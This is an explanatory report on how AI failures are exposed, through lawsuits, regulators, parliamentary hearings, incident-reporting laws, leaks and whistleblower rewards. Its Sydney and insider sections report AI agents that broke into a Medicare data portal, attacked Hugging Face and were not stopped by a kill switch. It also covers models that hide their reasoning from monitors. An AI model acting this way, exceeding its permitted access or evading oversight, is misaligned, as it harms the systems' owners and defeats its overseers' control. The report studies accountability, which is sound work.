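Many disputes never reach a public court because consumer contracts in the United States often contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator, usually with no public record. OpenAI's standard terms for American consumers have included one. The Supreme Court decided in 2011 that companies can generally use such clauses to rule out class actions. Children can often cancel contracts they sign, and in the first pages of her complaint, Garcia's lawyers cancelled any agreement her son had made with Character.AI. An adult who gets bad financial advice from a chatbot would find it harder to avoid arbitration.

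Small losses are another obstacle. Suppose a faulty pricing algorithm overcharges 500,000 people by $40 each. The company has taken $20 million, but no one will pay a lawyer to recover $40. A class action solves this if a court allows it and the customers know they lost money. Death and serious injury are worth suing over individually, which probably explains why so many chatbot lawsuits involve them. Those lawsuits are not representative of the harm chatbots commonly do.

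Lawsuits are not very good at detecting failures overall, because a lawyer generally needs a client who already suspects something. The families in Florida and California did find something that no one outside the companies had reported about their sons. But STAT, a health news outlet, was investigating nH Predict eight months before anyone sued UnitedHealth.

Lawsuits can change products well before a verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within days of the Raine complaint, and Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025, while the Garcia case was still under way. Congress and regulators were also pressing the companies by then, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone.

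Nearly a week after the Character.AI settlement became known, the company and the law centre that had represented the families issued a joint statement promising to work together on young people's safety. Minnesota's settlement with the cigarette makers required them to open their files to the public. A state can insist on that because it answers to its voters. A bereaved family has its own reasons to settle, including money, privacy and an end to the case, and a company will usually pay more to keep its documents private.

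## What have regulators and hearings exposed?

In the best-known cases, regulators mostly used their legal powers to obtain facts about failures that victims, lawyers or reporters had already made public. They should also be able to find failures that nobody has complained about, because unlike lawyers they don't need a client and can often demand records without suing first.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for reclaiming welfare payments that the government believed it had overpaid. It used simple arithmetic, so whether it was an AI system depends on the definition. A more sophisticated program could have gone wrong in much the same way. People on benefits reported their income every two weeks. The program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income for each two-week period.

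Suppose a student earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She reports everything correctly. The program averages her income to $1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, treats $13,000 as undeclared income from her time on benefits, and sends her a debt notice. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

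Welfare recipients were the first to notice the errors in Australia's Robodebt scheme, and by early 2017 many were complaining to newspapers and on social media. In 2019 a publicly funded legal service brought a test case for a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, and the department cancelled her debt before a judge could rule. The government conceded a second case, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared the debt in that case unlawful. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims.

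The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme began in August 2022, after the scheme's failure and illegality had already been established, and its contribution was to show what officials had known. It could compel people to testify and hand over records, and it reports that the government produced more than 958,000 documents. The hearings also overcame legal privilege and cabinet confidentiality, which normally keep government papers secret. In the first week, the public learned that lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging annual income would need new legislation, according to The New Daily's *‘Rushed and disastrous’* (2023). Officials had this advice about five years before the Federal Court gave the same answer. InQld (2023) reports the commission's finding that a former head of the department had taken steps in the Masterton case "designed to avoid public and political scrutiny of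 the scheme".

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about Australian government departments, investigated the Robodebt scheme in 2017 but did not conclude that it was unlawful. Australia's anti-corruption commission later found that a senior official had misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled a second department while preparing the scheme in 2015, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal court. When an inquiry can force people to answer questions, their answers often can't be used against them in court, so such inquiries tend to be better at explaining a failure than at punishing anyone for it.

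### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning program to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and staff examined those that scored highest. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small error, such as a missing signature, and it wrongly accused many parents of fraud. Tens of thousands got into financial trouble.

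The lawyer Eva González Pérez began fighting these decisions in 2014 for parents who had used the same childminding agency. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of about 230 families. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, helped by two persistent members of parliament, then turned a dispute about one agency into a national scandal. By the time a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020, the public already knew that the authority had wronged the parents.

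Official bodies still added facts that outsiders would have struggled to find. In July 2020 the data protection regulator, which could inspect the tax authority's systems, reported that using nationality in the risk scores was unlawful and discriminatory. Parents could not have learned this from their letters, just as Apple Card customers could not see how the bank's model worked. In October, while the committee was preparing its hearings, a memo from March 2017 became public. In it, one of the tax authority's lawyers advised that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. The committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December, and the government resigned in January 2021.

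### Cruise and the crash reports

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. People knew about the collision at once but learned about the dragging later.

Cruise met the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, the next day. The department said Cruise showed it the video only up to the first stop. It learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video, and suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Cruise said it had played the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to review the incident reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play all of it but had internet connection problems, and that they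 had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of pointing it out.

Of these cases, Cruise's comes closest to a regulator finding something first, and it depended on two agencies sharing information. A June 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also helped. It required companies that make or run automated vehicles to report crashes in which the system had been on within the previous 30 seconds. Cruise's first reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for the omission in September 2024. In November, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a month later. Without a duty to report, Cruise could have said nothing to NHTSA, and there would have been no false report to prosecute.

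NHTSA also publishes the crash reports as a spreadsheet, which is rare for any kind of AI failure. Its first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. But the totals don't show which company's cars are safest, because Teslas send crash data to their maker automatically, while another carmaker may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. Companies also don't have to report how far their cars have driven. Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. Tesla marked its descriptions of its 2025 robotaxi crashes as confidential, so readers could see that a crash had happened but not how.

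### The FTC's questions and the parents' testimony

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can order companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, whose chatbots can act as companions. It asked how they tested for harm to children, how they made money from users' engagement and how they enforced age limits.

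The families who sued OpenAI and Character.AI would like to read those answers, but the companies submit them privately to the FTC. The public has to wait for the agency's report. An earlier study of social media and video companies took from December 2020 to September 2024. On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The confirmation did not include any findings.

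Five days after the FTC sent its orders, three parents testified to a Senate subcommittee. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, had already sued, so most of what they described was in their complaints. An exception was Character.AI's claim that the last messages of Garcia's son were trade secrets. A mother from Texas, who testified as Jane Doe, said the company had tried to push her case into arbitration under terms that capped its liability at $100. No chatbot company testified, so the senators could not ask anyone what the companies had known. The hearing may still have had an effect, since OpenAI announced hours before it began that it would try to estimate users' ages and restrict what ChatGPT discusses with teenagers.

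### OpenAI in Sydney

An Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6, 2026 produced more new information, because an executive had to answer the questions. Parliament had set up the AI committee on August 20 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026), three weeks before OpenAI told the government that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare data portal in June. The hearing therefore depended partly on luck. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

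Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency that runs the portal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts better. Asked why it had not contacted ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical problem and so wrote to technical people, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. He also disclosed that, the week before, the company had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia. The committee could not check either company's account during the hearing.

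On November 23, in response to a senator's request for documents, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order. They confirmed that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, about four weeks before the company sent its email. They also showed that the email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, and that the agency rated the incident "low" in impact. On September 18 the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

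The committee also learned that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Within a week of the hearing, the committee advised the government in a letter to put independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

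On November 10 the Australian government said that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The recommendation it had accepted was softer. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes it as asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it came with no rule or start date. The recommendation came from a government review of the Medicare breach, the findings of which were not published.

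### Who has to report what

Governments elsewhere had already begun to require reports. The last row of the table gives the crash-reporting order for comparison.

| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish |
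| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring or credit software | Serious incidents | National authorities | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53, from 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
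| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of such models | Similar incidents | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to publish the reports |
| US crash-reporting order, from 2021 | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Crashes | NHTSA | At first 1 day for the worst crashes, since 2025 5 days | Most of each report |

Deployers of high-risk systems also have duties under the EU law. But the EU has postponed its main rules for these systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then.

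The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this omits many harms most people would call serious. California's definition is narrower. For example, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, although the law separately covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer. The agent that entered the Medicare portal read non-public statistics and injured nobody, so the incident probably would not have met either definition.

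Mengesha and colleagues say that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. That overlooks China, where Wei and Heim describe a 2023 regulation that requires generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. A duty to report illegal content serves censorship at least as much as safety, which may be why the two papers differ.

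By the end of 2026, none of the AI laws in the table had yet required any authority to publish even a count of reports. The EU's reports go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine them. Official publications therefore cannot yet show whether these laws have exposed failures that the public would otherwise have missed.

### Should the reports be public?

The argument for confidentiality is that people report more honestly if they don't expect punishment. Wei and Heim looked at reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that few try both to learn from accidents and to hold people accountable, because the two goals require opposite designs. Voluntary reporting to a regulator won't work if companies expect the regulator to fine them. American aviation deals with this by separating the roles. Pilots can report their own mistakes to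 NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

Australia's committee proposed something similar in its final report. Regulators would not be able to impose penalties using information that companies were required to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

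If outsiders would discover a hidden failure one time in 20, the fine for hiding it has to be more than 20 times what reporting would cost the developer, or hiding it is cheaper. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is at most $50,000, much less than the loss of one large customer. This calculation leaves out employees who might talk and executives who would report anyway. Still, a fine of that size is a weak deterrent when a failure is visible only in the developer's own logs, as Kwon conceded the Medicare breach may have been.

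Anonymity works less well for AI developers than for pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies fall under the California and New York laws. If a summary describes a coding agent escaping from a test environment in July, readers may guess whose agent it was. If the state removes enough detail to prevent that, other developers will learn little from the summary.

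The best argument for publishing reports is that an official who receives one in confidence may do nothing useful with it. OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half, and the agency that received it then wanted a say over what OpenAI made public. An agency that has been breached has its own embarrassment to avoid, so it is a poor choice as the only reader. The Ombudsman who examined Robodebt in confidence relied on an official who misled him, and no outsider could point this out. When NHTSA publishes a crash report, by contrast, rival companies, injured people and academics can compare it with what they know.

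Publication can also do harm. A detailed account of how an agent got into a website would help other attackers until someone fixed the vulnerability. Reports about chatbots may contain a dead teenager's messages, which his family may not want strangers to read.

*Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent agency to investigate the worst cases. It warns against relying on voluntary reports alone, because voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. Wei and Heim cite an emergency room study in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found others. California's law allows members of the public to report only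 critical safety incidents, which few of them would be in a position to see.

CSET models the investigating agency on the National Transportation Safety Board, which looks for the causes of American plane crashes. The board publishes its findings, but US law bars its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so people who give it information have less to fear. A similar agency for AI could publish the date, the system and the type of harm within days, and hold back the full account until the developer had fixed the fault and an investigator had checked it. Someone other than the developer would have to decide what stayed confidential in the meantime, or many reports might withhold as much as Tesla's.

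## What have insiders and leaked documents revealed?

Some of a company's employees already have the facts that a regulator has to demand. They may know what managers knew and decided, and how a system behaves where no outsider can watch it, such as in an internal test or across a carmaker's entire fleet. A leaked document can be strong evidence of a decision, because it may be the decision itself. A system's hidden behaviour is harder to confirm, because outsiders can't repeat the events described in a leaked log or an employee's recollection.

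### Tesla's complaints and Meta's rules

In May 2023 the German business newspaper Handelsblatt reported on about 100 gigabytes of internal Tesla files. They covered 2015 to March 2022 and included more than 2,400 customer complaints of sudden acceleration and more than 1,500 about braking. Lukasz Krupski, a former service technician in Norway, later identified himself as a source. A Fraunhofer research institute examined the files at the newspaper's request and found no reason to doubt that they came from Tesla's systems. Reporters also contacted customers, who confirmed their entries. Tesla more or less conceded that the files were genuine when it accused a former employee of stealing data.

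Genuine complaints don't prove that a car is faulty. NHTSA examined earlier claims of sudden acceleration in Teslas and concluded in January 2021 that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Tesla had delivered roughly 2.5 million cars by March 2022, so the files held about one acceleration complaint for every thousand cars, which doesn't show whether software or drivers were at fault. Outside evidence gives more support to the braking complaints, because NHTSA had opened an investigation in February 2022 after receiving 354 similar complaints. The files were most useful for showing how Tesla treated its customers, since staff had instructions to pass on technical findings only by word of mouth. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen the checks that drivers were paying attention, but NHTSA had been investigating since August 2021, so the leak deserves little of the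 credit.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that set internal standards for what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, which allowed chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, had worked on the Facebook Files and had tested Meta's chatbots for the Wall Street Journal earlier that year.

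Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the passages were errors that contradicted its policies and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. This explanation is hard to accept because the document had been approved, though the people who signed off its 200 pages may not have read them all closely. The document doesn't show how often chatbots did what it permitted. It prohibited describing sexual acts to a child, so it explains only part of what the Journal's testers had encountered. But Meta could no longer present the whole problem as something outsiders had manufactured. A senator announced an investigation the next day, and before the end of the month 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety.

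### What departing staff had to sign

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from admitting it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused although he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and carried his signature. They show that the company had adopted the clause, but don't prove that Altman had read it. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI began releasing former staff from the promise.

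No AI system had failed, but the agreements make the silence of OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 poor evidence that they had nothing to report.

The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold developers to account. They also argued that whistleblower law did little for them because it mostly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve any. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism of risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to protect staff who went public after those steps had failed.

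The letter described no particular failure, but Kokotajlo described one to The New York Times. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that the board found out through reports of the chatbot behaving strangely. Microsoft denied that the tests had used OpenAI's model, but later checked and admitted that they had included an early version of what became GPT-4. Users in India could see the odd answers, but only insiders could know which model was producing them or that the board had not approved the tests.

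### Warnings about monitoring

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed executives with concerns that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on September 29. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security followed.

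The Times saw the messages but did not name the employees. In the comments the newspaper printed, OpenAI's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the exchange. He said the company took such concerns seriously and needed to move faster on security. The article also disclosed the newspaper's copyright suit against OpenAI.

A leaked warning can seem to show more foresight than it did, because staff at large companies often raise warnings, and those about disasters that never happened rarely leak. The executives' reply is more revealing. If the account is accurate, they gave the release schedule as their reason for going ahead, like the manager at the hypothetical lender who couldn't move the launch date.

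The same article reports that outsiders struggled to get OpenAI's attention. In July the security firm Hacktron found a way into the company's systems that could have exposed employees' internal messages. OpenAI's head of information security called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, then apologised and paid them $6,500. In September another researcher, Patrick Wardle, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chat logs on a compromised device. His report stalled in the official programme until he contacted friends inside the company.

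Other employees had complained about a different danger, that outsiders might steal the technology. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had been raising this with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Employees with access to the source code could read technical details of projects they weren't working on, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. OpenAI replied that it stores its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls. In October prosecutors had charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room.

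The emails about monitoring may matter most in court. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, and it asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Employees who warned executives in writing would be obvious witnesses to what the company knew.

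Some insiders went public under their own names that autumn. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left after more than three years and wrote in The Atlantic that the company fixes problems only once they emerge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he cited the Hugging Face attack and a "kill switch" that had failed to stop an agent, and urged AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts. His essay was mostly a judgement about why failures kept happening, which he was well placed to make.

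Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity. He did so days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, which had shaken him, according to The Wall Street Journal. In his case, outside evaluators prompted an insider to speak, and the evidence he reacted to came from a rival company.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

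OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had argued for preserving the written reasoning that lets people monitor a model. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on the subject, and in the summer of 2026 Balesni helped write a proposal that companies agree not to build models that hide their reasoning.

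On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had written a similar proposal, of passing on details of its model designs. They called three employees into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones they found chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal, set to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three employees in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

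The table sets the two sides' accounts next to each other, as they gave them to the Journal and in public statements.

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |
| Signal | OpenAI had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
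| Contact with outsiders | The three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures | Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt |
| An executive's email | OpenAI had no problem with the access itself | Wang says OpenAI told her this was the reason, though she had opened one email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the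 company also cited a "pattern of misconduct".

All three safety researchers fired by OpenAI say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. In their open letter, they also said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no more details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

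Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI has not said what information was allegedly leaked or who received it, although Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned architecture (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The deleted Signal messages might have helped either side. OpenAI may also have sincerely suspected a leak but been wrong about these three people. Balesni has suggested something similar, saying that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation after an exhausting summer.

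Much of the commentary has come from people with a stake in the answer. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), which Koch wrote with two co-authors who also help AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. News reports support the sequence of events and Korbak's role in the METR investigation, but they don't establish that OpenAI had promised to share the disputed information. The suspected leak concerned model designs, which even Anthropic's much more generous agreement with METR excludes. The commentary's claim that OpenAI kept one agent incident quiet until outside investigators found it is better supported. Nolan, a news reporter, writes that the company reportedly knew for months about the incident, which took place on a German wiki.

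Greenblatt's roles show why staff might find the rules confusing. He was chief scientist at Redwood Research, METR had contracted him to help read OpenAI's logs, and he was campaigning for the proposal that Balesni had taken up. A message to him could have been part of an authorised investigation or an unauthorised disclosure, depending on its contents.

If OpenAI is right, evaluators also have reason to worry, because companies will let fewer of them in if employees use those contacts to pass on trade secrets. If the researchers are right, an employee can lose a job for helping an evaluator the company invited. Employees who don't know which account is true have good reason to be cautious either way. Wang said she feared that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the letter asked OpenAI to state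 clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. But if the critic of its November assessment programme is right, some assessors work under a clear but restrictive rule that they may speak only to staff the company has approved.

At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). It is doubtful whether the three legally count as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California protects people who disclose information to the government or within their company, but not to private outsiders.

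### Why insiders are scarce in the counts

Employees revealed about a sixth of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' table, but whistleblowers disclosed only three of Hadan and colleagues' 202 AI incidents. The simplest explanation, at least for incidents at AI companies, is that these companies have few employees. Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development were 8% to 10% of the staff at the leading developers. That would put the total at about 14,000 to 17,000, fewer than worked at Enron before its collapse. Hadan and colleagues also counted incidents at shops and public bodies, though, which have far more staff. The petition suggests that AI employees are quite willing to express general alarm, but very few have disclosed a particular failure.

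Money and secrecy may not fully explain that difference. OpenAI's exit agreements attached a financial penalty to speaking out, and employees of a fast-growing company may have a fortune in its shares. But many employees in the fraud study also worked for companies that offered stock options and expected confidentiality, and some still came forward. Those who did could usually point to a crime, while an engineer who thinks a model needs more monitoring may have no broken law to report, as the right-to-warn signatories argued. Employees also need access to the evidence. Haugen and Krupski could both search widely in their employers' systems, and if AI companies respond to spying by limiting what each employee can read, fewer people will be able to gather evidence as they did.

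Another explanation is that outsiders can often see AI failures, or that there is no insider, as with fake images. We can test part of this by removing the 78 incidents that involved fake content. Even if all three whistleblower cases are among the remaining 124, they make up only 2.4%. Insiders also were not the first to expose the Hugging Face attack, the failure that outsiders were least able to see. The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI reached the press more than two months after the attack became public.

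The databases probably list some insiders' disclosures under the news media, as they would Meta's rules and the OpenAI emails. Employees would account for the same share of those 124 incidents as they did in finance if about 18 of the 49 disclosures listed under the media came from insiders. Reading the original stories could show how many did. The exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter would not appear in the databases, because neither describes an AI incident.

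Some AI failures can't be leaked because nobody inside the company knows about them. A person who commits accounting fraud knows about it, and so do some colleagues, but a company can sell a biased model without anyone there having measured the bias. If Earnest Operations never tested its loan models for bias, as Massachusetts alleged, its employees had no test results to leak.

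## Do rewards and legal protection bring failures forward?

An employee who has evidence of a failure still has to decide whether reporting it is worth the risk. Legal protection can reduce that risk by forbidding her employer to punish her and letting her claim compensation if it does. A whistleblower reward can give her a further reason to report, because she receives a share of the money the government recovers as a result, whether or not her employer punishes her.

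### A share of the penalty

The False Claims Act, a US law dating from the Civil War, lets a private person sue a company for cheating the federal government. The complaint stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. According to the Justice Department, the whistleblower typically receives between 15% and 30% of the recovery, and the share is usually higher if she pursues the case without the department. If a hospital overcharges the government by $10 million and ends up paying $30 million, the whistleblower would typically get between $4.5 million and $9 million.

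Whistleblowers don't have to sue under the SEC's programme, which Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis. They send the agency original information about a breach of securities law, and if that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the agency pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects. It normally starts from the full 30% if that would be $5 million or less, unless the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing, waited too long or interfered with the company's own reporting system.

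The table gives the figures for the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September.

| | False Claims Act | SEC programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongdoing covered | Fraud against the federal government | Breaches of securities law |
| Whistleblower's share | 15% to 30% of the recovery | 10% to 30% of penalties collected, if they exceed $1 million |
| New reports | 1,297 lawsuits, a record | About 27,000 tips |
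| Awards | More than $330 million | More than $60 million, to 48 people |

The False Claims Act figure for awards comes from Mondaq. It is about 6% of the $5.3 billion that the Justice Department reported from whistleblowers' suits that year, although their usual minimum share is 15%. This is partly because the government hasn't received all of the money. TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* points out that the department's totals include judgments still on appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen.

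The number of SEC tips is misleading too. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), two people sent about 12,000 of them. Excluding those, there were roughly 300 tips for every person who received an award, though most awards were for tips from earlier years. An insider with documents has much better odds than someone who only suspects a fraud. An award can also be worth nothing if the agency has not collected any money, as happened in 2025 to one whistleblower who had helped it win a case.

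The SEC's treatment of whistleblower claims varies from year to year. It awarded $255 million in 2024, and its staff shrank by 17% in 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). In the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August, total payouts were slightly above the previous year's, but the average award was the smallest on record, according to Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. An employee deciding today whether to report a fraud can't know how the agency will treat claims when it considers hers several years later.

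### Does the money bring people forward?

In Dyck and colleagues' study of large corporate frauds, employees revealed 41% of the cases in healthcare and 14% in other industries, which implies about seven of 17 cases and 19 of 135. Healthcare whistleblowers can often use the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills. The healthcare sample is small, but a gap that wide would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

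Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards. Its workers might be quicker to object because patients' lives are at stake, or might work more closely with the executives who commit fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to come forward than those elsewhere. Employees revealed more frauds in industries with fewer layers of management, but the gap between healthcare and other industries barely changed after accounting for this.

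They also tested whether rewards encourage baseless accusations. A smaller share of shareholder lawsuits ended in dismissal or a settlement below $3 million in healthcare than in other industries. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because a baseless complaint under the False Claims Act could end at the Justice Department without any shareholder hearing of it.

Three of the employees in the study had received money from False Claims Act suits: two got $35 million and one got $70 million, after waiting five to ten years. Most whistleblowers got no such payment. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

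Later research mostly supports the finding that money matters. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied appeals court rulings in different parts of the United States that interpreted the False Claims Act more or less favourably to whistleblowers. Where a ruling improved the chance of a reward, people filed more suits. The Justice Department also spent longer investigating the suits and joined a larger share of them, which suggests the extra suits were not worthless. In a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020), rewards made people more likely to report a dishonest manager and did little to weaken their other reasons for doing so.

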